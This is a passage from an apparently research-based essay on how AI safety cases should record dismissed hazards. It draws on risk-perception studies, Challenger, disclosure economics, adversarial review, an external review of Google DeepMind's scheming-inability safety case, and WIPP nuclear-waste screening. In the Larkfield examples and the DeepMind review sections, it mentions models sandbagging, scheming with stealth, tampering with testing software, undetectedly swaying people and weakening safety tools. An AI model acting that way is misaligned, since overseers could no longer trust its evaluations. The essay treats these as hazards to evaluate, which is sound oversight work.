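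Slovic and colleagues expected this to happen with real risks. People tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine or remember it, so discussing a remote danger can make it seem more probable, regardless of the evidence. They give the example of biologists who publicly raised the hypothetical risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One commentator recalled that people praised the scientists at first, but the scariest scenarios then got the most publicity, and people eventually vilified the scientists. Larkfield might fear the same reaction if it names a radiological device.

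However, a fault tree lists causes without arguing that any of them is harmless. A dismissed hazard comes with such an argument, which may reassure people. Lucas learned that Thiokol had raised a concern and that both teams had discussed it thoroughly and agreed there was no problem. He testified that he therefore didn't see an issue. He relied on knowing that experts had examined the hazard instead of judging their reasons himself.

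One official under pressure on launch day is weak evidence about readers in general, but his case suggests an experiment. Researchers could write a safety case with a serious mistake in one of its dismissals. They could give some readers no list of dismissed hazards, some a list marked "resolved", and some a list with full reasons. Other readers would get the same three versions with the mistake corrected. If the list raised readers' confidence equally with or without the mistake, it would be reassuring them without improving their judgement. If readers given full reasons became less confident only when the mistake was present, the reasons would be helping them judge the safety case.

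### How readers compare one hazard with another

A reader with a list must also decide which entries deserve attention. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated annual US deaths from each of 41 causes. As a starting point, the researchers told them that motor vehicle accidents caused 50,000 deaths a year.

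| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 |
| Tornado | 99 | 564 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 |

People generally knew which causes of death were very common and which were very rare. But they overestimated deaths from botulism by a factor of about 90 and underestimated deaths from stroke by a factor of about 30. They also thought homicide killed more people than diabetes, when it killed about half as many. In general, they overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated undramatic ones that kill one person at a time.

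Newspapers had similar biases. The two newspapers studied carried about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The number of deaths a newspaper reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates, and the correlation was stronger when the researchers controlled for the true number of deaths. They noted that newspapers might be following their readers' interests instead of shaping them.

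Readers of Larkfield's list would probably notice the radiological device before the agent deleting a customer's data. That is reasonable if they care most about severe harm, but they may also assume that the more dramatic hazard is more likely. Names alone give them no way to correct that assumption. Adding an estimate of each hazard's likelihood, with the evidence behind it, would at least give them something to check.

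The form in which people are asked to estimate a risk also affects their answers. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment that asked four groups how deadly various conditions were, with the question worded differently for each group. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people who have a heart attack die from it. Its average answer was about 13,000, and the true figure was 16,250. Another group estimated how many people survive a heart attack for each person who dies, and its answers implied only 131 deaths per 100,000.

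These people made their own estimates, and a reader who receives a number may do better. Larkfield would still be wise to give every hazard's probability in the same form. If one entry gives the chance of harm per year and another gives the number of safe conversations for each harmful one, few readers will be able to tell which hazard is more likely.

### How far to trust an expert's estimate

Even a clearly printed probability may reflect overconfidence. In another experiment from the same research, people decided which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time, not the roughly 99% those odds imply. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were still wrong about one time in ten.

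The researchers then gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on probability and on how to match their confidence to their accuracy. This helped only a little. People still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of their answers, but only 83% of those answers were correct, when at least 98% should have been. Most participants in these studies were also eager to bet on their confidence, and they lost money, which the researchers returned.

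Experts had similar trouble when they had to rely on judgement. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. In other studies, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the answer fell outside 20% to 50% of the time, rather than the expected 2%.

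These results make the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flawed argument in Ord and colleagues' example look too low for a judgement made without much data. However, they come from seven engineers judging a single case, who could all have made the same mistake, and a question about an embankment is different from one about an AI system. When Larkfield screens out hazard 6 at below one in a hundred million, the reader should give more weight to what its staff measured than to how confident they were.

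Slovic and colleagues also collected common reasons experts overlook ways a system can fail. Two of these reasons suggest useful questions about almost any dismissed hazard.

One question is whether several safeguards could fail together. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for different safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. An AI developer that relies on three safeguards against the same hazard would need to ask whether one stolen password could defeat them all.

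The other question is whether a safeguard will change how people behave. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on land that can flood, so each flood did more damage and average yearly losses rose. Larkfield's approval step for hazard 11 has a similar weakness, because users who see dozens of harmless requests a day may start approving requests without reading them. The test in which the step stopped 990 of 1,000 attacks would not reveal this if the testers read every request carefully.

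### Whether giving a reason makes the author more careful

Making authors give a reason for each dismissal might force them to think harder, or it might just make them better at defending what they have already decided. Thiokol's managers produced their reasons for launching Challenger in about half an hour, while two of their own engineers explained why they were wrong.

Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would not work. When they could not, they recommended the launch. Boisjoly recalled a colleague's complaint that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, pointed out that they could never have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of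 them did not.

The shift in the burden of proof also changed what inconclusive evidence implied. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the temperature data were not totally conclusive, but that some of them pointed in the wrong direction and the launch was far outside the company's experience. Thiokol's managers treated the inconclusive data as a reason to launch, although the same data would have been a reason to wait if the company had to show that the seals were safe.

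A safety case is supposed to start from the presumption that the system is unsafe. Larkfield could close hazard 12 by writing, "We found no conclusive evidence that the model underperforms on purpose," but under that presumption the sentence gives no reason to close the entry. Some readers would still take it as good news, which is an easy mistake because the wording is the same whether the system is presumed safe or unsafe.

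Before it runs the training experiment, Larkfield could decide what result would keep the hazard open, which would make its reason easier to judge. Its entry might then read, "We would have kept this open if scores had risen by more than three points. They rose by one." A reader could dispute the three-point limit, but she would know that Larkfield had considered how it might be wrong before it saw the result.

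## How adversarial and non-adversarial reviews handle dismissed hazards

So far, Larkfield has decided what its readers learn about the nine hazards it dismissed. A regulator could instead appoint an opponent to argue that the model is unsafe. The opponent would have a strong reason to raise any hazard that Larkfield left out. If opponents did this reliably, developers might not need to list their dismissed hazards.

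This arrangement is called adversarial review. In non-adversarial review, one neutral party, or the developer itself, gathers and weighs the evidence on both sides. Economists and lawyers have compared the two for decades, mostly with courts in mind.

### When silence gives a company away

Even without an opponent, a company may reveal bad news because its silence would look worse. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explain when this happens. Suppose four companies sell similar products, whose chances of being dangerous are 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it. If all four keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 2.5%. The companies at 1% and 2% then gain by publishing their figures. Buyers now assume 3.5% for the two still silent, so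 the company at 3% publishes as well, and buyers can work out that the last one is at 4%.

The argument holds only if buyers are suspicious. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested how suspicious people are. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and this raised their earnings because the guesses that followed were too high on average. The people who saw incomplete fault trees made a similar mistake.

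Buyers must also know that the company has the figure, an assumption Ronald Dye dropped in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If buyers can't tell whether a company has looked, it can hide a bad result by letting them think it has no result.

Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that hazard 6, the radiological device, is real, and a 50% chance that Larkfield tested for it, whether or not it is real. Larkfield reports only favorable test results.

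| What happened | Probability | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield tested, and the hazard is not real | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | Good news |
| Larkfield tested, and the hazard is real | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | Silence |
| Larkfield did not test, and the hazard is not real | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | Silence |
| Larkfield did not test, and the hazard is real | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | Silence |

The total probability of silence is 0.6, which includes a 0.2 probability of silence about a real hazard. A reader who sees silence should therefore put the chance that the hazard is real at 0.2/0.6, or one in three. That is worse for Larkfield than readers' initial estimate of one in five, but if Larkfield knows the hazard is real, it is much better than an honest report, which would make readers certain that the hazard is real.

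If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real and *q* the probability that Larkfield tested for it, the general formula is:

P(real | silence) = p / (1 − q(1 − p))

If a developer stayed silent, the chance that the hazard is real would be 71% with *q* at 0.9 but only 22% with *q* at 0.1. Silence therefore looks worst for a developer with a reputation for thorough testing, and a careless one can hide bad results more easily.

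If Larkfield must list every hazard it examined, readers can tell whether it withheld a result or never examined the hazard. They can infer that the result for hazard 6 was bad if the hazard is listed without one, but they return to their estimate of one in five if it isn't listed. Larkfield then gains nothing by withholding the result, provided someone can check that the list is accurate.

The compulsory list gives companies less reason to investigate, because they must reveal what they learn. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) identifies this drawback. Without the list, readers' estimate is 33% if Larkfield doesn't test. Testing helps its reputation, with a 0.8 chance of lowering the estimate to zero and a 0.2 chance of leaving it at 33%, for an average of about 7%. With the list, the estimate is 20% if Larkfield doesn't test. Testing has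 a 0.8 chance of lowering it to zero and a 0.2 chance of raising it to 100%, which also averages 20%. If Larkfield cared only about what readers think, it would have no reason to pay for the test.

Most developers also care whether their product hurts people, so the effect should be weaker in practice. Still, a rule that covers only examined hazards is not enough by itself. Somebody also has to say which hazards a competent developer should have examined, and an adversarial reviewer is well placed to do that.

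### How much an opponent can find alone

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that competition can lead even a naive decision-maker to the right answer, as long as someone who wants the truth known also has the evidence. If hazard 6 is real, an opponent of Larkfield wants that known, but her access to the model, the test results and the staff determines whether she has the evidence.

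Suppose she works independently and has some chance of finding the hazard if it is real. The table shows what readers should conclude if neither she nor Larkfield reports anything, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Opponent's chance of finding a real hazard | Chance that the hazard is real if both are silent |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% |

An opponent who finds nine in ten real hazards would make the list of dismissed hazards nearly unnecessary, while one who finds one in ten would add almost nothing. Outsiders who work from published documents probably find closer to one in ten of the hazards that only testing would reveal. They may be much better at finding flaws in published arguments, because they can do that by reading.

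### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator

Opponents also have to make the effort to look for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two people with opposite aims may gather more of it than one neutral person.

Suppose Larkfield's board can release the model widely, withdraw it or continue a limited trial. Evidence can favour release or withdrawal. The board continues the trial if it sees no evidence, or if it sees evidence for both, since the two cancel out. Looking for each kind of evidence costs the investigator *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The board can tie pay only to its final decision.

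A neutral investigator earns a bonus *w* whenever the board changes course. If she looks for one kind of evidence, she earns the bonus with probability *x*. If she looks for both kinds, she earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The second search therefore adds just *x*(1 − 2*x*) to her chances, and it is worth her while only if:

w ≥ K / (x(1 − 2x))

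Now suppose the board hires one advocate for release and one for withdrawal, and pays each a bonus if her side wins. When the other advocate searches too, each wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*), so she will search if:

w ≥ K / (x(1 − x))

With *x* at 0.4, the neutral investigator needs a bonus of 12.5*K*, and the board pays 6*K* on average. Each advocate needs a bonus of about 4.2*K*, and the board pays an average of 2*K* in total, which equals the cost of the two searches. Once *x* reaches 0.5, no bonus will make the neutral investigator do both searches, because the second search is at least as likely to lose her the bonus as to win it.

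The result depends on how the board pays. If the board could see each piece of evidence and pay *K*/*x* for it, one neutral investigator would do both searches for 2*K*. A neutral reviewer can therefore work well if her clients judge her on how thoroughly she searched, whether or not they like the verdict.

Each advocate in this model looks only for evidence that helps her own side. Larkfield's staff, by contrast, can get good or bad news from the same test of hazard 6, and paying them when the system is released gives them a reason to hide the bad news. The model gives a reason to hire someone to argue that the system is unsafe, but not to excuse Larkfield from reporting what it found.

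### Experiments on legal procedure

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested whether lawyers search harder for evidence when they represent one side. Law students played lawyers who could buy facts about a case and decide when to stop. Some represented one of two opposing clients, while others investigated for both sides. The partisan lawyers searched harder than the neutral ones only when the first facts they found went against their client.

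The lawyers' extra effort brought out more evidence, but it also made the evidence as a whole look more balanced than the underlying facts were, because the lawyer with the weaker case kept searching until she had something to show. Similarly, a determined opponent could make the safety of Larkfield's model look like a closer question than it is if the model were safe, and Larkfield's own staff could do the same if it were dangerous.

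*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) compared how well opposing parties and a questioning judge brought out a hidden fact. The adversarial procedure did better when the side that didn't know the fact had some hint of it, while the judge-led procedure did better when only one side knew anything about it.

At first, usually only one side knows about a dismissed hazard. An opponent who has never heard of the trial in which Larkfield's model tried to persuade 200 employees to reveal their passwords will not think to ask how the company chose those employees. Even a one-line list entry for hazard 8 gives her a hint to ask. The experiment used a simple mock dispute, so it is weak evidence of how large this advantage would be in a technical review.

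Working for one side can also change how experts read evidence. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with standard risk assessment tools. They led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores.

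Someone hired to argue that a model is dangerous may overstate a hazard, and Larkfield's staff may understate it. The two errors may differ in size, so a decision-maker who hears both sides can't assume the truth lies halfway between them and needs to see the test results.

### What prosecutors must hand over

American criminal trials are strongly adversarial, but the courts do not expect the defence to find all the evidence for itself. John Brady, on trial for murder in Maryland, admitted taking part in the crime but said his companion had done the killing. Brady's lawyer asked to see the companion's statements, and prosecutors showed him several but withheld one in which the companion admitted to the killing.

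In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused if the defence requests it and it is material to guilt or punishment. In United States v. Agurs (1976), the court held that the duty can apply without a request.

The same reason applies fairly well to safety cases. Prosecutors have the police and the case files, and Larkfield has the model, the test results and the staff. Both hold most of the evidence, and motivating the other side does not give it access to that evidence.

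The rule also has a weakness that would matter for AI, because prosecutors decide for themselves what is material and the defence may learn about a wrong decision years later or never. If Larkfield had to share only the hazards it considered important, it could honestly leave out hazard 6, which it had called negligible. A disclosure duty for developers would therefore have to cover the hazards they dismissed.

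### Putting an AI system on trial

*Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, recommends adversarial review for AI. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, had pointed out that safety arguments often leave out important considerations and that evaluators may not notice. The paper therefore proposes that third-party experts write a "risk case" against each system, which evaluators would read alongside the developer's safety case before deciding.

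Haddon-Cave used "Risk Case" as a new name for the safety case. In the AI proposal, different people write the safety case and the risk case, which other authors call a counter-case.

The proposal includes several rounds of exchange and discussion in person, modelled on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration. Those committees are made up of outside experts, often let the public take part, and record any discussion that does not involve sensitive intellectual property. Clymer and his co-authors also want experts to put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund organisations to do the work.

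Even if both sides put in equal effort, the developer would know more than the opponents. Larkfield's staff could have spent a year with the model before the opponents saw it, and opponents who don't know about nine dismissed hazards would use part of their budget rediscovering them. The paper accepts that teams looking for ways to cause harm will inevitably miss some, which applies to opponents as well as to developers' own testers.

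There is little evidence on whether the proposal works for AI. Feakins and colleagues note that none of the alignment safety case research they list, including the paper by Clymer and his co-authors, has been formally peer reviewed. The most detailed trial of the proposal so far is the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The case against Google DeepMind's safety case

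*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system is unsafe, which they consider a powerful way to counter the confirmation bias of those who write a safety case.

Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them. It concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm because the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If either ability were enough by itself, Google DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both.

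#### Routes to harm that the safety case left out

The reviewers tested the first step by working out four ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm. The table describes them in simplified form.

| Route to severe harm | Does the model need stealth and situational awareness? | The reviewers' view of its plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety tools, and a later model takes advantage | Probably situational awareness, but generally not stealth | Low to moderate, and rising |
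| Staff rely on AI so much that they no longer understand or control their own systems | No | High unless oversight is strong |
| A misaligned model causes harm directly | Yes, but less than Google DeepMind assumed | Low to medium-high, depending on the kind of harm |
| An employee's mistake gives the model too much access or freedom | No, although both would help | Moderate without further safeguards |

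In one example of the last route, an engineer lets a coding agent change a live system's settings. A colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, and the system fails under ordinary traffic, taking payment processors and hospitals offline. The model hides nothing and may not be misaligned.

Google DeepMind could reasonably reply that its safety case concerns scheming and that mistakes are a separate subject. Its staff had discussed mistakes as a risk category in another paper. But the safety case does not mention that it excludes them, so the reviewers could not tell whether the company had ruled this hazard out of scope or forgotten it. The company could have made this clear with one sentence in a list of dismissed hazards.

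#### Doubts that Google DeepMind had already admitted

Two of the reviewers went through the argument claim by claim. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work. They ended up with 20 defeaters and marked ten that Google DeepMind had already noted. For example, the company had written that a model may act too fast for human overseers, that the stealth tests may be too hard or too specific, and that the comparisons with human performance were few and noisy.

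The other ten are mostly about where the system begins and ends. Google DeepMind tested mainly the model by itself, but employees would use it with tools, memory and access to company systems. These could give the model information it would otherwise have to work out, or let it build a harmful result from steps that each look harmless. Its developers might easily overlook this if they think they are testing only the model.

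Adversarial review helped in a different way with each half of the list. For the ten known doubts, the reviewers insisted that Google DeepMind explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. A company's own staff can stop noticing that such an explanation is missing, and the reviewers had no reason to overlook it. Finding the ten new doubts required people who thought about the system differently.

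The fish-counting method requires two independent lists, but the reviewers had read Google DeepMind's paper before they made theirs. The overlap of ten is therefore not evidence that few doubts remain.

#### The three counter-cases

In one counter-case, reviewers criticized Google DeepMind's use of tests. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests depend on the same insight, that the model has to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers found that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the safety claim and two were weak evidence against it. The tests also record only what a model does, so a model that understands its situation but chooses not to act on it would get the same score as one that doesn't understand.

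The reviewers add that no amount of such testing could be enough for the most dangerous systems. Safety-critical industries typically aim for a severe failure probability of around one in a billion. If all the tests were independent and realistic, a model would have to pass about three billion in a row to support that figure with 95% confidence. The reviewers judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities in the tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks them in real use.

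Another counter-case concerns human oversight. Google DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to cause sabotage. The reviewers reply that models work faster than employees, produce more than anyone can check, and run as many copies with the same flaws. In Google DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

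The remaining counter-case covers problems that could arise in the organisation around the tests, even if the tests themselves are sound. A good result for one version of a model may not apply to the next. A model that helps to write the testing software could tamper with it. Commercial pressure could also weaken oversight after the tests, a possibility that Google DeepMind had itself raised.

All three try to show only that Google DeepMind has not yet justified its conclusion, which is much easier than showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm. The reviewers treat any one sufficiently strong objection to the tests as enough to undermine the claim, so the developer has to answer every such objection. A board that receives a counter-case needs to know how serious each objection is, because even a fairly good safety case may attract 20 of them.

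#### What the missing list cost the reviewers

Google DeepMind had not published a hazard log or a description of the complete system, so the reviewers spent part of their four person-months creating their own. Barrett and colleagues write that, with close contact with the company, they could have quickly rejected the safety case for reasons they found very early and asked for the missing information before continuing.

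The reviewers could see on first reading that the safety case was incomplete, and many of the problems in their final report were among their initial doubts. A few more documents would probably have helped them more than extra time with the same ones. This supports the idea that an adversarial reviewer still needs the developer's list of dismissed hazards, although one review of one company's paper cannot establish it.

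The reviewers also left things out, including detailed diagrams of two counter-cases, but they listed the points they had noticed at the start and not followed up. One is that the safety case covers whether the model is able to scheme but not whether it is inclined to. Outside reviewers who ask a developer to disclose the hazards it dismissed should expect to publish a similar list of points they did not pursue.

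The reviewers also held Google DeepMind to the standard for a real deployment decision, though they admitted that the safety case might have been only a research exercise. They praise it as unusually explicit about its own weaknesses, and worry that criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases. That worry is reasonable, because half of the doubts they list were already in Google DeepMind's paper, and a company that had admitted nothing would have been harder to criticise. Regulators can reduce this disadvantage for candid developers by making every developer publish the same kind of list.

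### Google DeepMind's position since the review

Google DeepMind could comment on a draft of the review, but the published version does not report what it said. The company does not appear to have replied in public. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe two years of work by the company's AGI safety and alignment team without mentioning the review. They say the team uses the stealth and situational awareness tests to assess newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. They also describe tests of whether a model is inclined to sabotage. These tests address a point the reviewers noticed but did not develop, though Shah and Farquhar do not present them as a response to the review.

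Google DeepMind's own procedure is mainly non-adversarial. Google DeepMind (2025) said it reviews safety cases before an external launch when a model reaches a relevant critical capability level, one that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, adds a lower tier of "tracked" levels, one of which covers stealth and situational awareness. The company assesses the residual risk of a model that reaches either kind of level, and involves outside experts "as needed".

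Under the framework, a model that reaches none of these levels is acceptable, on the grounds that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute seriously to harm. This screening is only as reliable as the levels. If the reviewers are right that severe harm can happen without stealth or situational awareness, a model could pass this screen for misalignment and still be dangerous through an employee's mistake. Google says that its other safety practices cover risks outside the framework. To check this, a reader would need a list of the excluded hazards and the practice that covers each one.

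An adversarial reviewer would be useful here, because the people who set the levels are likely to find them sensible. But if Google DeepMind had kept its requirement for stealth in an internal screening rule and announced only that the model was below every level, reviewers would have had nothing specific to challenge.

### What each kind of review needs from the developer's list

| Kind of review | What reviewers need from Larkfield | What could go wrong without it |
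|---|---|---|
| An opponent with access to the model and staff | The name of every hazard examined, and all results that count against the safety case | She never asks about a problem that only Larkfield has seen |
| An opponent with published documents only | The full list, with the reason and evidence for each dismissal | She spends her time reconstructing the list, or attacks points that Larkfield has already answered |
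| A neutral outside reviewer | The full list, the evidence, and any disagreement among the staff | She accepts Larkfield's account because nobody puts the other side |
| Larkfield's own staff | The full list, with the result that would reopen each entry | The people who dismissed a hazard also judge whether they were right |

An adversarial reviewer with good access needs the least from the list of dismissed hazards, since she can test the model and look for her own reasons, but she still needs the hazards' names. A neutral reviewer needs more, because her task doesn't particularly push her to search for what Larkfield overlooked. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR partly makes up for this by asking the company to confirm assumptions it might not have written down.

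A regulator could combine the two approaches by having a neutral reviewer check the list while a separate team writes a counter-case. The team would give the reviewer objections to investigate, and the reviewer would correct the team's tendency to exaggerate. The extra work seems easy to justify for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but one careful neutral reviewer would probably be enough for a minor update to the approval step.

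#### Whether to read the list first

Reviewers who read Larkfield's 12 hazards before making their own list are likely to think of variations on those 12. They may then miss, for the same reason Larkfield did, that the agent could spend a user's money. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out the routes to harm themselves before comparing them with the developer's. They also recommend that reviewers judge the residual risk and the weakest parts of the argument before seeing the developer's opinion. They prefer each reviewer to make an assessment alone before the team discusses it, so that the first speaker does not influence everyone else.

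Their own review could follow this advice only in part. They read the safety case, which described Google DeepMind's three threats, before brainstorming their own. Reviewers need to know something about a system before they can say what might go wrong with it, so the solution is to separate the system's description from the analysis of its hazards. Larkfield could first tell the reviewers what the agent can do, who will use it, what it can access and which harms are in scope. The reviewers would write their list of hazards, give a dated copy to the regulator, and only then open the hazard log.

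Comparing the two lists would show the reviewers where to look. If a hazard is only on Larkfield's list, they should check the reason for dismissing it, since they may have missed the hazard because they don't know the system well enough. If a hazard is only on their own list, they should ask whether Larkfield ever considered it. Independent lists also let the reviewers estimate how many hazards both teams missed.

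Delaying Larkfield's reasons even further may help. Shah and Farquhar report a study in which people checked facts in an AI system's output. Evidence gathered by an AI helped them a lot, but details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could lead them to trust it too much and reduced their overall accuracy. Safety reviewers are experts, and the reasons they read come from people, so the effect may be smaller. It would still take little effort to let them see that the model persuaded none of 200 employees, and form an opinion of that result, before they read that Larkfield considers hazard 8 negligible.

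Some reviewers do not have time to make an independent list of hazards. A team with four days, like the one that examined OpenAI's Astra model, might spend all of them rediscovering hazards that the developer could have named in a minute. Such a team could have one or two members spend the first day making their own list without seeing the log, while the others start checking the dismissals that would cause the most harm if wrong.

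## How other fields report what was examined and ruled out

Long before AI safety cases existed, fields such as nuclear waste disposal, medicines, accident investigation, automated vehicles and financial auditing had rules or customs for recording what their experts examined and ruled out. Some of these records are public, while others are open only to inspectors.

### Nuclear waste repositories

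Nobody can test a nuclear waste repository for 10,000 years before filling it, so its operator has to calculate how it will behave. The result depends on which events the operator includes, because a calculation that leaves out earthquakes can't show any releases they might cause.

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) holds plutonium-contaminated waste from American weapons work in a salt formation in New Mexico. The US Department of Energy runs it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must periodically recertify it. *Scope of performance assessments* (2006), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each application to identify every process and event that may affect the repository, including sequences and combinations of them. The department must say which ones its calculations include and document why it left out the rest. It may leave out anything with less than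 one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart E—Technical Criteria* imposes a similar duty on the applicant for the repository planned at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, which the government stopped funding before it was built. The applicant must give the technical basis for including or excluding each item, and must evaluate an item in detail if leaving it out would significantly change the radiation people could receive.

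Two other provisions for Yucca Mountain address problems that AI developers also face. Applicants should not exclude an important parameter simply because it is hard to quantify precisely. They must also apply the probability threshold to a whole class of events with a common natural cause, such as all credible earthquakes, so they can't divide earthquakes into many rare kinds and screen out each one. Under a similar rule, Larkfield would have to combine all its kinds of data leak before comparing them with a threshold.

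#### A public list of 245 items

The Department of Energy's *Appendix SCR-2019 Feature, Event, and Process Screening for PA* (2019), an example of what the WIPP rule produces, covers 245 items, each with its own identifier. A summary table gives each item's classification and shows whether the argument or the decision has changed since the previous application. The rest explains the decisions.

The department began with a Swedish list that drew on nine earlier studies. It restored items the Swedish compilers had dropped as irrelevant to their own design, then added others specific to New Mexico after project staff and outside stakeholders looked at a draft. It also published the unedited list, so readers can see what it merged or removed.

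It excludes items because of regulation, low probability or low consequence. Low consequence also covers helpful effects, because ignoring them raises the estimated releases. These five entries, in simplified wording, show how much the reasons vary.

| Item | Decision in 2019 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| W50, electric currents between different metals | Excluded, low consequence | Most of the metal is iron, so the effect on corrosion should be minimal |
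| W52, radiation splitting the water in brine | Included, formerly excluded | The gas it produces is no longer insignificant |
| W53, radiation breaking down paper, plastic and rubber | Excluded, low consequence | Gas production falls as the nearby material is used up |
| W54, helium from radioactive decay | Excluded, low consequence | At most about 1.3 litres a year |
| W114, mechanical failure of the barriers between waste areas | Excluded, low probability; formerly included | The barriers are now made of salt |

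A reader can check the helium entry with a calculator. The entry starts from 4.07 million curies of waste, or 1.5 × 10¹⁷ decays per second, each producing one atom of helium. Dividing by the 6.022 × 10²³ atoms in a mole gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ moles per second, but the entry prints 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. Its final figure of 1.3 litres a year, at the pressure expected in the repository, matches the lower rate. The 5.5 is probably a misprint, and helium can still be dismissed.

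The entry on paper, plastic and rubber gives readers more detail to question. The experiments behind it lasted up to 4.9 years, and the department extrapolated their results to 100 years. It estimates that by then each unit of radiation would produce less than 1% as much gas as at the start. A specialist could dispute this extrapolation only because the entry includes the length of the experiments.

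#### How radiolysis came back into the calculation

Radiolysis, in which radiation splits the water in salty groundwater, produces hydrogen. The gas can raise the pressure in the repository, and EPA (2025) links high pressure to larger releases if someone later drills into the waste. Earlier applications excluded radiolysis because, based on a 1979 study, it seemed to produce little gas compared with rusting iron and microbes.

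In 2019, the department reversed the decision. It cited an increase in alpha-emitting waste and a new comparison in which radiolysis and microbes produced gas at the same order of magnitude. The calculation now includes gas from radioactive material dissolved in the brine and some of the gas from solid radioactive material touching the brine.

Another entry in the same document gives the amount of long-lived, alpha-emitting waste assumed in each application. It was 3.44 million curies in the original 1996 application, 2.06 million in 2014 and 3.30 million in 2019. The increase since 2014 therefore cannot fully explain why radiolysis mattered in 2019 but not in 1996. The newer analysis must account for part of the change, and a reader could reasonably ask whether the original exclusion was sound, which the entry on radiolysis does not address.

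#### What the rule has achieved

Few decisions change between applications. At the first recertification, EPA's *Compliance Recertification Application Review* (2006) found that 106 of 237 items had not changed. Of the 131 that had changed, 118 differed only in updated descriptions or added support for the original argument. In 2019, the department updated 84 of 245 items and changed four decisions. Only one of the four, radiolysis, moved from excluded to included.

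This stability may mean that the original screening was good, or that the department seldom re-examines old decisions closely. Some evidence supports each explanation. EPA found that several entries on natural processes omitted newer information, such as underground data that industry had collected since 1996. It told the department to keep up to date, but expected the new information to change few decisions, if any.

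EPA can reject evidence as well as comment on it. When the department asked to add two waste panels, it submitted an analysis of a repository with 19 panels. EPA found that this analysis could not support a decision about a repository with 12, and required a new one. It then ran its own calculations with inputs it considered more suitable before approving the request in July 2025. According to EPA's *WIPP News*, the agency also rejects data from certain plutonium experiments because their conditions do not match the accepted model of the repository.

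EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification* explains that each application opens a public docket and a public comment period. When EPA updated that page on 29 September 2026, it was still applying the rule and expected the next application by 26 November. The Yucca Mountain rule was still in the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026.

Even this regime excludes some items for weak reasons. The department admits it could not estimate a meaningful probability for most items it excluded as improbable, so it used qualitative arguments. It assumes a probability of zero for natural events that have left no trace in the surrounding region. That assumption is fairly reasonable for a salt bed about 250 million years old, but an AI developer that has seen no incidents in two years has much less reason to make it.

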